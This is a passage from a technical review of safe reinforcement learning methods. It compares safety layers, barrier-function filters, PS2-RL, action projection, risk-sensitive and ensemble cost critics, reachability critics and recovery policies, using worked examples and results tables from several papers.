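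Dalal and colleagues compared their method with reward shaping, which penalises the agent for coming near a boundary. They tried six widths for the penalised zone, and the agent violated the constraints with all of them. But they didn't vary the size of the penalty. It was 1 on the ball tasks, where the largest reward for a step was also 1, and 1,000 on the spaceship tasks, where reaching the target earned 1,000. We therefore don't know from this experiment whether larger penalties would also have failed.

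The layer also did much worse when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on six other tasks in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023). Adding it to TD3, a refinement of DDPG, reduced unsafe steps from 95% to 13% on a four-legged robot with a speed limit, but only from 5.4% to 5.2% on a Safety Gym navigation task. Zhang and colleagues blame the layer's linear approximation and one-step horizon. Their set-up also put the layer at a disadvantage because the only signal was a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when a violation occurs, with no earlier sign of danger.

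### Barrier functions, filters and shields

Control engineers deal with momentum by using a control barrier function, a function h of the state x that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. Suppose that the system moves according to

$$\dot x=f(x)+G(x)\,u ,$$

where u is the action, f describes how the state changes when the controls are at zero, and G describes the effect of the controls. An action is acceptable if

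$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+G(x)u\big)+\alpha\big(h(x)\big)\ \ge 0 .$$

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h, so h may fall quickly when the system is far from danger, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the edge. For example, suppose a vehicle directly controls its speed u towards a wall, h is the distance to the wall in metres, and α(h) = h. The condition becomes u ≤ h. The vehicle may approach at 2 m/s from 2 m away, but only at 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m away, and it never reaches the wall.

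The condition is linear in u, so finding the nearest acceptable action means minimising a squared distance subject to linear limits, which is a quadratic programme. With a single condition, the solution has the same closed form as the linear safety layer, but adding more conditions or limits on the motors usually requires running a solver at every step.

Choosing h is the difficult part. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can slow down by at most 5 m/s every second needs 10 m to stop, so if it is 6 m from the wall, it will crash even if it brakes fully. The distance to the wall is still positive at that point, so it is not a valid barrier function for this car. A valid h must be positive only in states from which some sequence of possible actions keeps the system safe forever. These states form a control-invariant set.

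*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) points out that the usual methods for finding such sets scale poorly with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and 10²⁰ for ten.

If the designer knows the equations of motion and has a valid h, a system that starts inside the set never leaves it as long as every action satisfies the condition. This hard constraint holds for any policy, including an untrained one.

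Engineers can apply the same check inside the policy, as a differentiable layer, or outside it, as a safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes two other common kinds of filter. Predictive filters simulate an action's consequences before allowing it, and reachability-based filters compute the largest control-invariant set in advance. A shield is a similar check, usually built on a simplified, finite-state model of the environment.

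Some filters limit the total cost over a whole episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a cautious policy that the designer already has. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the remaining cost if the agent took the action and the cautious policy then took over. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately. For example, if the limit is 25 and the cost so far is 18, the agent may take an action with a predicted remaining cost of 5 but not one with 8, ignoring discounting.

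This filter uses a learned model of the environment instead of exact equations, so its guarantee is weaker. The safety constraint holds in every training episode with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the designer chooses, provided the model's error estimates are sound and some further assumptions hold.

### The Unrolling Safety Layer

Zhang and colleagues designed the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL) to account for costs further ahead without a model of the dynamics. USL relies on Q_C, a cost critic's prediction of discounted future cost, and combines a penalty during training with a correction at every step.

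For the penalty, the actor learns to minimise

$$-Q_R(s,a)+\kappa\,\max\big(0,\;Q_C(s,a)-\delta\big),$$

where Q_R is the reward critic's prediction, δ is here a threshold on predicted cost, and κ is a fixed weight. Zhang and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and κ = 5 on all six tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain cost of 1 a hundred steps ahead adds 0.37 to Q_C, so a threshold of 0.1 makes the agent respond to dangers more than a hundred steps away.

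For the correction, the layer takes the actor's proposal and changes it in small steps until the predicted cost is below the threshold:

$$a_{k+1}=a_k-\frac{\eta}{Z_k}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial a_k}\max\big(0,\;Q_C(s,a_k)-\delta\big).$$

Z_k is the largest entry of the gradient, so with η = 0.05 each step changes the most influential control by 0.05 and the others by less. The layer takes at most 20 steps, which is enough to move a control from its maximum of 1 to 0.

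The layer does not guarantee that the real system will satisfy the constraints, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as enforcing hard constraints, because the critic can be wrong and the steps may not reach a safe action. The critic also has to learn from violations, so the agent must commit some during training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the penalty and the correction separately, so their results help show how much a structured method adds to a simple one. The penalty alone needs only an actor, a reward critic and one cost critic, so it is a risk-regularised method. The table gives average return and the share of unsafe steps for the four-legged robot and for a drone whose circular path lies partly outside the permitted area.

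| Version | Robot: return | Robot: unsafe steps | Drone: return | Drone: unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TD3 | 1,382 | 95.3% | 245 | 24.2% |
| Penalty only | 1,016 | 5.1% | 242 | 0.5% |
| Correction only | 989 | 38.9% | 212 | 0.6% |
| Penalty and correction | 966 | 0.6% | 242 | 0.1% |

The penalty removed about 95% of the robot's unsafe steps. Adding the correction reduced the unsafe share further, from 5.1% to 0.6%, but lowered the return by 5%. The value of that reduction depends on how much harm each violation does. The correction alone did badly on the robot because an agent that ignores safety proposes actions too far from safe ones for small changes to fix. On the drone, both versions with the penalty had unsafe shares so close to zero that the difference probably does not matter. Small differences also deserve little weight because another table in the paper gives plain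 TD3 an unsafe share of 48% on the same drone task, twice the figure here.

USL can also be too cautious. On the Safety Gym task, it had a return of 6.4 with 1.5% of steps unsafe, whereas a Lagrangian version of TD3 had a return of 12.3 with 2.5% unsafe. Unless the violations are serious, reducing unsafe steps by one percentage point does not justify roughly halving the return.

### PS2-RL: a guarantee from a learned backup policy

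Yun and colleagues try to keep the guarantee of a barrier function without finding a large control-invariant set by hand. Their method, PS2-RL, starts from a small region where safety is easy to prove. For a drone, this is a region around steady hovering that the drone provably never leaves under a standard linear controller. A state outside the region also counts as safe if a backup policy can bring the drone into the region within a fixed time without breaking any limit on the way. A computer can check this by simulating the backup policy.

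Training has two phases. In phase I, the backup policy learns to reach the small region quickly. It receives a reward of β^N for arriving safely after N steps and nothing if it breaks a limit first. With β = 0.99, the reward is 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100. In phase II, the backup policy stays fixed while a second policy learns the task. At every step, a final layer solves a quadratic programme to change the proposed action as little as possible while ensuring that the backup policy could still reach the small region. For the drone, the layer checks 101 points along a simulated two-second recovery.

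The guarantee does not depend on how well either policy has learned. If the backup policy is poor, it can recover from fewer states, and the layer restricts the task policy more, but the system stays safe. In the drone experiment, a backup controller designed by hand recovered successfully from 60% of the relevant states, and learning raised this share to 84%.

In exchange, PS2-RL requires the designer to know the exact equations of motion, which must have the form given above and no randomness, as well as the provably safe region. Each episode must start in a state from which the backup policy can recover, and the controller must run fast enough that nothing unsafe happens between checks. Yun and colleagues tested the method in simulators that follow the assumed equations, so their perfect safety record confirms the mathematics but does not show how well the layer would handle gusts of wind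 or an error in the drone's mass. They suggest that a differentiable simulator could replace the equations in future, though the layer's constraints would then be approximate and might need extra safety margins.

### How correction distorts learning

An agent that always trains with a correction may never learn to be safe by itself. Yun and colleagues took their best drone policy and switched off the final layer, which corrects its actions. The drone then crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes, by half a metre on average. They also added the layer to a policy that had trained without any safety mechanism. That policy was safe in every episode, but training with the layer in place made the tracking errors 41–45% smaller.

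However, learning with a correction is harder than ordinary learning because many proposed actions lead to the same executed action. In the example with g = (2, 0), the layer turns (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0.5) and (3, 0.5) all into (0.25, 0.5). The three proposals earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward to prefer the one closest to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this action aliasing and shows that its effect depends on where the correction is applied.

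Suppose that the best action is (0, 0.5), which is safe, and that the actor currently proposes (1, 0.5). If the correction is part of the policy, training has to differentiate through it. Where the constraint binds, the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal is

$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial a}=I-\frac{g\,g^{\top}}{g\cdot g}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The critic may correctly indicate that the first control should be lower, but the zeros cancel that part of the gradient, so the actor keeps proposing (1, 0.5) while the machine executes (0.25, 0.5).

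If the correction is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of the proposals themselves. Every first setting above 0.25 has the same result, so a perfect critic's estimates would be flat there and give the actor no direction either. But a real critic's errors can create a slope that leads the actor out of this region. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do less harm when the correction is in the environment.

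They also prove that the best achievable return is the same for both placements. For some algorithms with random policies, such as A2C (a simpler relative of PPO), the updates are also identical. The placement matters for algorithms like TD3, whose critic evaluates individual actions and whose actor follows the critic's gradient.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With weight w, the agent loses 0.56w for proposing (1, 0.5) but only 0.06w for (0.5, 0.5), so it learns to propose actions closer to the safe ones. If the filter is in the environment, the program subtracts the penalty from the reward. If the correction is in the policy, the program can add the penalty to the actor's loss, but this stops moving the actor once its proposals reach the boundary of the safe set, at (0.25, 0.5) in the example. Markgraf and colleagues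 proposed training a second critic to predict future penalties, and found that this could move the actor into the interior of the safe set.

Markgraf and colleagues compared these options on a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and the heating of a building, with seven training runs each. The filter used control-invariant sets or other safe sets derived from known dynamics. Without a penalty, TD3 did much better with the filter in the environment than in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the two were about equal. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. With a remedy, at least one version of the filter in the policy always matched or beat the filter in the environment with a penalty, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computation. For each remedy, they tried four weights between 0.1 and 2 and plotted the best. On the pendulum, a large weight could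 make performance much worse when the filter was in the environment.

An ordinary agent with an external filter and a penalty in its reward is therefore a strong competitor to a differentiable layer. Other experiments support this. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of dealing with unsafe actions on a pendulum and a drone: replacing them with another safe action, projecting them to the nearest safe action, and removing them from the agent's choices beforehand. Replacement performed best, although it is comparatively simple to build. Adding a penalty for each intervention improved training. Markgraf and colleagues report that penalties proportional to the correction often work better than constant penalties or none, and that Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig confirmed this on a real drone in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2025).

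### Why a filter need not reduce the return

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not limit performance, although many researchers have concluded from such difficulties that filters inevitably do. A perfect filter changes an action if and only if the action could take the system out of the largest control-invariant set. Since it leaves safe actions alone, the filtered agent can still follow any safe policy. Every action the agent executes is also safe, so the best return with the filter equals the best return of any safe policy.

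This is consistent with what Markgraf and colleagues found. In the example above, the filter would let (0, 0.5) through unchanged, so the best policy is available, but an actor stuck at (1, 0.5) does not find it. Oh and colleagues show that an algorithm proven to converge on ordinary problems will also converge with the filter. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms rarely have such a proof, and the theorem does not cover how long learning will take.

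Perfect filters are also hard to obtain, and a filter that blocks some safe actions can rule out the best policy. In experiments with PS2-RL, for example, a vehicle had to follow a curve that partly left its lane. Its average error was 0.97 m with a hand-designed backup policy and 0.53 m with a learned one, which could recover from more states. Both versions were always safe. Oh and colleagues report that agents with less restrictive filters had no violations during training on Safety Gymnasium and that their final performance was at least as good as that of unfiltered agents.

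### PS2-RL against penalties of 1 and 1,000

Yun and colleagues also compared PS2-RL with much simpler SAC agents, trained with a fixed penalty of either 1 or 1,000 subtracted from the reward for each step that ended in an unsafe state. The two tasks were the vehicle in its lane and a drone flying a vertical loop whose top lay half a metre above a ceiling that the drone must not cross. They trained ten seeds of each method and tested each seed on 1,000 episodes, counting an episode as safe only if every step was safe. The errors are typical distances from the reference path, averaged over the middle half of the seeds.

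| Method | Vehicle: error (m) | Vehicle: safe episodes | Drone: error (m) | Drone: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty 1 | 0.53 | 1.8% | 1.00 | 47.3% |
| SAC, penalty 1,000 | 1.11 | 100% | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 0.52 | 30.0% | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| Barrier-function filter | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |

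The high-penalty agent was nearly as safe as PS2-RL. It had no violations in 10,000 episodes with the vehicle. With the drone, few episodes were unsafe, and the worst overshoot was 4 mm. It also tracked better than the barrier-function filter on both tasks, and its position error with the drone was lower than that of PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup policy. PS2-RL's clearest advantage was its tracking error, which was about half that of the high-penalty agent.

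The vehicle's reference path is a sine wave with an amplitude of 2.5 m, but the lane extends only 1.8 m to each side. A vehicle that followed the reference inside the lane and drove along the edge elsewhere would have an error of about 0.35 m, while one that drove straight down the middle would have an error of 1.77 m. With the barrier-function filter the error was 1.75 m, so the filter hardly let the vehicle follow the curve. The high-penalty agent's error was roughly halfway between 0.35 m and 1.77 m.

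Two penalty values are too few for a fair test of whether a simple method could do better. At the peak of the curve, a vehicle at the edge of its lane is 0.7 m from the reference, for which the reward function deducts 50 × (0.7/1.8)² ≈ 7.6 per step. With a penalty of 1, the agent loses 1 per step by leaving the lane but can avoid a deduction of up to 7.6. Leaving therefore increases its reward, and a safe share of 1.8% is about what this objective should produce. With a penalty of 1,000, even a 1% chance of touching the boundary has an expected loss of 10 per step, more than the agent can gain by following the curve closely. An agent whose actions are partly random during training will then keep well away from the edge, which probably explains much of its error. With a penalty of 20 or 50, leaving the lane would still reduce the reward, but the agent could drive much closer to the edge before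 the expected penalty outweighed the gain. Yun and colleagues did not test any value in this range, although they tried at least twelve settings for the barrier-function filter.

The Lagrangian agent adjusts its own weight, λ, so it gives some indirect evidence about intermediate weights. On the vehicle task, it tracked as well as PS2-RL but was safe in only 30% of episodes, so a good weight may not be easy to find. But this result also depends on how quickly λ changes. Yun and colleagues set the agent's cost limit to zero, and because the cost is never negative, the gradient update can only raise λ. A larger step size or longer training would have made the agent stricter.

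A better choice of penalty could reduce or perhaps remove the difference in tracking error, but it could not guarantee safety or keep the agent within the limits while it was still learning them. PS2-RL can do both, though only for systems whose equations the designer already knows.

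## Extra critics and safety policies

Barrier functions and PS2-RL can guarantee safety because the designer knows the equations of motion. Without those equations, an agent has to learn from experience what is dangerous, and many methods add networks to help it do so. Some are critics that estimate what an ordinary cost critic leaves out, such as how much the cost varies or whether a crash is already unavoidable. Others are policies that take control when the main policy leads the agent into danger. The most informative experiments remove one of these networks and leave the rest of the agent unchanged.

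### Critics that predict the spread of cost

An ordinary cost critic predicts only the mean future cost, so it would predict 5 both for a route that always costs 5 and for one that costs 100 in one episode out of twenty and nothing in the others. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Yang, Simão, Tindemans and Spaan introduced in 2021, extends SAC with a critic that predicts the variance of future cost.

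The variance critic can learn from single steps, as the ordinary one does. Let Q and V be the predicted mean and variance of discounted future cost, and let Q′ and V′ be the same predictions one step later. The future cost is the current step's cost c plus γ times the future cost from the next step, so the training target for V is

$$c^2+2\gamma c\,Q'+\gamma^2\big(V'+Q'^2\big)-Q^2 .$$

WCSAC then assumes that future cost follows a normal distribution. If α is the share of worst outcomes, φ the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of its cumulative distribution, the CVaR is

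$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q+\frac{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{V}.$$

For the worst 10% of outcomes, the fraction is 1.75. Route A has a standard deviation of 21.8, so the formula gives 5 + 1.75 × 21.8 ≈ 43, compared with a true CVaR of 50. Route B has no variance, so the formula correctly gives 5, and the agent can tell the two routes apart. The estimate is less accurate further into the tail. For the worst 5% on route A, it is 50, half the true value of 100, because a normal distribution makes extreme costs much rarer than they are on this route.

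A quantile critic predicts the cost at many points of the distribution without assuming that it is normal. The average of its highest predictions estimates the CVaR. Yang and colleagues used such a critic in 2023. But it has more to learn, and its highest predictions depend on the episodes that the agent sees least often.

### Ensembles that measure ignorance

An agent can also be unsure of an action's cost because it has little experience of that action. To detect this, a designer can train several cost critics separately and compare their predictions, which tend to differ more where data are scarce.

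Disagreement between critics cannot replace a prediction of the spread of costs. After thousands of episodes on route A, every critic in the ensemble should predict a cost of about 5, so there would be almost no disagreement even though one episode in twenty still costs 100. An ensemble is more useful against exploration risk, the harm that comes from trying unfamiliar actions.

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, add an ensemble of five cost critics to PPO. Each critic starts from different random weights and learns from a random 80% of the samples in each update. If σ is the standard deviation of their predictions for an action, the method penalises the action by

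$$\sigma\,\big[\phi(c_0)-c_0\,\Phi(-c_0)\big].$$

This expression comes from Louis Bachelier's 1900 formula for the price of an option. It gives the average amount by which a normally distributed quantity exceeds a reference level, here c₀ standard deviations above the mean. Since c₀ is fixed, the bracket is a constant. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a plain penalty on σ with the same coefficient would be identical, so the option formula only sets the value of that coefficient.

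With their settings, the bracket is 0.0145, and a further weight of 0.15 reduces the penalty to about 0.0022σ. The program adds this to the cost advantage, so σ, the standard deviation of the critics' predictions, would need to be about 460 to have the same effect as a cost advantage of 1. The program also multiplies the sum by the Lagrange multiplier λ, so disagreement between the critics has no effect when λ is zero. On the Ant task, λ was above zero in only 0.1% of the logged updates.

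Hou and colleagues compared seven methods on five tasks, with five seeds and a million steps per run. For five of the methods, the table shows the average return and the CVaR of the cost per step over the worst 5% of episodes. Tail-weighted PPO gives extra weight to the worst sampled episodes and needs no distributional critic.

| Method | Goal | Button | Push | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
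| BCPPO (ensemble) | 17.4 / 0.17 | 15.3 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.20 | 773 / 0.013 | 1,287 / 0.16 |
| PPO, quantile critic | 10.0 / 0.35 | 18.6 / 0.42 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 533 / 0.011 | 797 / 0.12 |
| Tail-weighted PPO | 17.1 / 0.05 | 14.2 / 0.28 | 0.19 / 0.28 | 607 / 0.009 | 910 / 0.07 |
| WCSAC | 0.0 / 0.006 | −4.8 / 1.38 | −2.25 / 1.08 | 3,129 / 0.016 | −195 / 4.44 |
| PPO-Lag | 18.8 / 2.01 | 14.8 / 1.35 | 0.41 / 1.33 | 3,498 / 0.099 | 3,943 / 0.54 |

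No method had both a higher average return and a lower CVaR than BCPPO on any task. This is a weak test, because a method passes it on any task where it has the highest return or the lowest CVaR. BCPPO was better on both measures in 13 of the 30 comparisons with other methods, but the 95% confidence intervals supported both differences in only three of them.

The quantile critic did not help much. Tail-weighted PPO had a higher return and a lower CVaR on Goal, Hopper and Ant, and the two methods performed about equally on Push. On Hopper, WCSAC had four times BCPPO's return and a similar CVaR, but it failed to learn the other four tasks. Hou and colleagues wrote their own version of WCSAC and did not tune the methods to each task, so these failures may be weak evidence about the original.

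The costs were also artificial. The agent incurred a small cost for large actions and an occasional larger one when the numbers in its observation became too big. With only 20 test episodes per policy, the "worst 5%" is the single worst episode.

PPO-Lag's CVaR was high partly because it failed to control its mean cost. On Goal, its mean cost per step was 1.46, twelve times BCPPO's, although both had the same limit. BCPPO adjusts λ with a PID controller that stops accumulating past violations while λ is at its upper or lower bound. When Hou and colleagues removed this safeguard, CVaR rose on all three tasks they tested, including from 0.41 to 0.67 on Button. Removing the disagreement penalty had mixed effects. The full method had a better return on Button, a lower CVaR on Push, and an advantage in both on Hopper, with large differences between seeds. Ten critics were not clearly better than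 five. The controller therefore made a more consistent difference than the ensemble.

The ensemble did detect missing data, though using that signal to make a policy safer is a separate problem. Hou and colleagues removed one region from the training data of fifteen policies, retrained the critics, and checked whether disagreement among them could identify that region. They measured this by the probability that the critics disagreed more at a random point inside the region than at one outside it. That probability was 0.10 to 0.17 higher than when they removed the same amount of data without targeting a region.

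### Measuring uncertainty with one critic

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), which estimates uncertainty with a single cost critic instead of an ensemble. USC responds to the earlier conservative safety critic, which deliberately overestimates costs so that the agent does not mistake an unfamiliar action for a safe one. If the critic overestimates costs everywhere, its predictions become too uniform to guide the actor towards safer actions.

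USC is most conservative where the critic is uncertain. Let g be the gradient of the critic's prediction with respect to its own parameters, and g_i the same gradient for the i-th sample in a batch. The uncertainty score is

$$u=g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top+\delta I\Big)^{-1}g ,$$

where δ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. Take a critic with two parameters, δ = 1, and a batch of 100 samples whose gradients are all (1, 0). A new action with gradient (1, 0) has a score of 1/101, because the samples have already told the critic a lot about the parameter it depends on. An action with gradient (0, 1) has a score of 1, since nothing in the batch bears on the second parameter. USC sets the strength of its conservatism to log(1 + u), and doubles it if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

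After each update, a refinement step selects the most uncertain samples and estimates their costs from similar samples with low uncertainty. It then moves the critic's predictions part of the way towards these estimates.

Bethell and colleagues tested USC on six tasks with DDPG as the base algorithm. The table gives return / cost for four of them.

| Critic | CarGoal2 | CarButton1 | CarButton2 | HalfCheetah |
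|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DDPG) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 5.71 / 21.82 |
| Ordinary cost critic | 7.54 / 5.65 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 3.19 / 0.32 |
| Conservative | 8.65 / 5.28 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 4.13 / 2.71 |
| USC, no refinement | 8.84 / 5.44 | 6.31 / 6.37 | 7.49 / 8.02 | 6.64 / 0.62 |
| USC | 8.84 / 5.05 | 6.38 / 6.01 | 7.69 / 6.32 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

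The paper's headline claim is that USC reduces violations by about 40%, but in the text this figure comes from comparing USC with plain DDPG, which ignores cost, on CarButton1. On that task, the ordinary critic and the conservative critic both had slightly lower costs than USC, but USC's return was 25% higher than the ordinary critic's and 16% higher than the conservative critic's.

The refinement step lowered the average cost on all six tasks, usually with little change in return. But on HalfCheetah, the return fell from 6.64 to 3.76. Bethell and colleagues did not test refinement with an ordinary critic, so it is unclear whether it would work without the rest of the method.

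They also compared the critics' maps of danger on CarGoal2 with the true positions of the hazards. USC's error in the direction and steepness of the cost was 83% smaller than the ordinary critic's. Its agent's cost was only 11% lower, well within the variation in the results, so a much better critic does not necessarily make an agent much safer.

### Critics that predict whether escape is possible

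The car in the earlier example, 6 m from a wall but needing 10 m to stop, is doomed although it has not yet incurred any cost. A reachability critic learns to recognise such states. Let h(s) measure how far a state s is beyond the safety limit, with negative values for safe states. The critic estimates the worst value of h that the agent will meet if it acts as safely as possible:

$$F(s)=\max\Big(h(s),\ \min_a F(s')\Big),$$

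where s′ is the state that follows action a. If h is minus the distance to the wall, the car has h = −6. But even with full braking it would end up 4 m past the wall's position, so F = 4. States with F at or below zero form the largest control-invariant set, the same set that a perfect safety filter needs, and the critic tries to learn its boundary without equations of motion.

An ordinary cost critic adds up future costs, so it mixes how likely a violation is with how long it lasts. The reachability critic takes the maximum future cost instead, which suits hard constraints better because a single violation breaks one. In practice, the critic needs a discount factor to learn stably, and its errors matter most at the boundary of the safe region, where the agent may have little safe experience.

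Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), which Yu, Ma and colleagues proposed in 2022, requires F to be at or below zero wherever that is possible. RESPO, which Ganai and colleagues proposed in 2023, also estimates whether the agent can still avoid a violation. If it can, the agent maximises return while staying safe. Otherwise, it minimises the remaining violations. A standard Lagrangian method with a constraint in every state gives no sensible guidance for the doomed car, because no action can satisfy the constraint and λ would rise for ever.

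### A multiplier for every state

The Lagrangian method uses one λ because it limits one number, the average cost of an episode. A constraint that must hold from every state needs a λ for each state. There are too many states to list, so a multiplier network takes the state as input and outputs λ(s). This lets the agent act more cautiously beside a wall than in open space.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why these networks oscillate more than a single λ does. The gradient update already overshoots, and a network that raises λ in one state also raises it in similar states, so the overshoot spreads to states that needed no correction.

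The spring model of the Lagrangian method shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that there are n states, that the cost in each responds only to its own λ, and that each change to one state's λ changes every other state's by a fraction k of the same amount. If the violation x is the same in every state, then

$$\ddot x=-b\eta\,\big[1+(n-1)k\big]\,x .$$

With 100 states and k = 0.5, the bracket is 50.5, so the cost swings about seven times as fast as it would under separate multipliers with the same step size. Real agents update in rounds, and faster swings leave them less time to correct an overshoot. They also visit only some states in each round, so some multipliers are always out of date.

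The paper's method, ALaM, adds a quadratic penalty on violations, which takes effect immediately, while the multipliers are still adjusting. The derivative of (ρ/2)x² is ρx, so a violation of x has the same effect on the actor as raising λ(s) by ρx. This is the proportional term of a PID controller again, and it damps the swings in the same way. ALaM also trains the multiplier network by regression towards a target value for each state, much as a critic is trained, instead of pushing its outputs up or down after each violation. The paper reports that ALaM, with SAC as the base algorithm, achieves better safety and higher returns than earlier methods, as well as steadier training.

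*Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) uses a network to adjust the size of the penalty to the degree of violation. APPO does something similar without a network, using a quadratic penalty that grows faster than the violation, and it came close to CSPO on PointGoal. A penalty network is therefore justified only if it outperforms a well-chosen formula, not just a fixed weight.

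### Policies that take over or hold back

Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a safety critic and also trains a second policy solely to avoid violations. The critic estimates the risk of each action the main policy proposes, and the recovery policy takes over if that risk is above a threshold. The main policy can then be optimised for the task.

*Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (2025) adds a second network, the regulator, to scale down the main policy's action when the regulator predicts a violation. This keeps the action's direction and avoids an abrupt change of controller. But it works only if a smaller action is safer. Less thrust may help a robot approaching an obstacle, whereas a hovering drone falls if it has too little thrust.

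Recovery RL has to learn its recovery policy, and both that policy and the critic that triggers it may be poor early in training. SOOPER, the filter on total episode cost from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, instead switches to a cautious policy that the designer already has. This avoids relying on a poorly trained recovery policy, but the designer's policy must be safe from the start.

All such takeovers complicate learning because the recorded actions no longer come from one policy. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for PPO, which assumes that the policy it is updating produced the data.

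Their simulated robots must learn to walk or run with as few falls as possible. A recovery policy takes control whenever the robot's height and tilt are too far from normal, and returns control once the robot is back in the safe region. This region starts small and grows during training. The recovery policy was trained beforehand with SAC and stays fixed.

SafeExplorer makes three changes to PPO. The first is to leave recovery steps out of the actor's gradient. The probability of an episode is a product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses. Only the main policy's actions depend on the parameters θ, so if R is the safe region, the gradient of the average return is

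$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{t:\,s_t\in R}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\times\text{return}\Big].$$

The return still includes what happens after a takeover, so the agent can learn that leaving the region was a mistake.

The second change is to calculate the value of a state where recovery begins, instead of training the critic to estimate it. The program gives no reward during recovery, so if recovery takes k steps and succeeds, the value is γ^k times the value of the state where the main policy resumes. With γ = 0.99, a 20-step recovery multiplies that value by 0.82. The third change is an imitation loss, which makes the main policy more likely to choose the recovery policy's actions, but only those from successful recoveries.

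### How much the recovery policy helps

Daneshmand and colleagues ran ten seeds on three robots: HalfCheetah, Ant and a model of the four-legged Unitree Go1. The table gives the average number of falls during training, and the return on Ant, where the methods differed most clearly.

| Method | HalfCheetah: falls | Ant: falls | Ant: return | Go1: falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 259 | 17,458 |
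| Recovery RL (adapted to PPO) | 1,298 | 51,987 | 76 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 1,153 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lag | 9 | 3,586 | 1,530 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 2,698 | 830 |

SafeExplorer had 21 to 255 times fewer falls than PPO. The simpler constrained methods matched it on HalfCheetah, as did CPO on Ant, though with less than half the return. On Go1, however, CPO fell in nearly every episode, despite a limit of one fall in twenty. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that poor tuning does not explain these failures, but they ran both constrained methods with mostly default settings.

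PPO had little direct incentive to avoid falls. A fall ended the episode, but the explicit penalty was 1 on HalfCheetah, where returns were in the thousands, and zero on Go1. On Ant, the robot still received its usual bonus for being upright in the step when it fell. The comparison therefore does not show how PPO would perform with a substantial penalty for falling.

The table also excludes falls that occurred while the recovery policy was learning. Daneshmand and colleagues report 168 of these on HalfCheetah, 17,723 on Ant and 5,469 on Go1. If they are all counted against a single run, SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO drops to a factor of 21 on HalfCheetah, 2.0 on Ant and 2.8 on Go1. Its total on Ant becomes 18,589 falls, about 22 times CPO's and 5 times PPO-Lag's. On Go1 its total becomes 6,299, which is only half of PPO-Lag's. The extra falls would hardly matter if the recovery policy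 learned in simulation and then protected a real robot, but all of these experiments took place in simulation.

Daneshmand and colleagues also tested SafeExplorer with some of its parts removed. The table shows results as return / falls. The first and last rows use ten seeds, and the others use five.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery steps kept in the gradient | 4,884 / 165 | 1,364 / 4,505 | 6,004 / 2,844 |
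| Recovery steps removed | 1,982 / 306 | 222 / 50,011 | 4,374 / 972 |
| Removed, with calculated values | 3,870 / 73 | 174 / 35,481 | 4,473 / 926 |
| Full method, with imitation | 3,855 / 15 | 2,698 / 866 | 5,509 / 830 |

Correcting the gradient alone did not help on HalfCheetah or Ant. The version with the incorrect gradient had a higher return than the full method on HalfCheetah and Go1, but many more falls. On Ant, almost all of the improvement came from imitation, which adds a term to the loss and needs a recovery policy to imitate. In a separate batch of ten seeds, the corrected gradient and imitation, without the calculated values, gave 2,866 / 662 on Ant, at least as good as the full method.

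Imitation also made the agent less dependent on the recovery policy. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched that policy off after training on Ant, SafeExplorer had a return of 3,124 and 90 falls, while PPO had a return of 299 and 939 falls. On the Go1 robot, the recovery policy still controlled about 5% of steps at the end of training. The drone trained with PS2-RL, by contrast, broke its limit in every episode without its safety layer.

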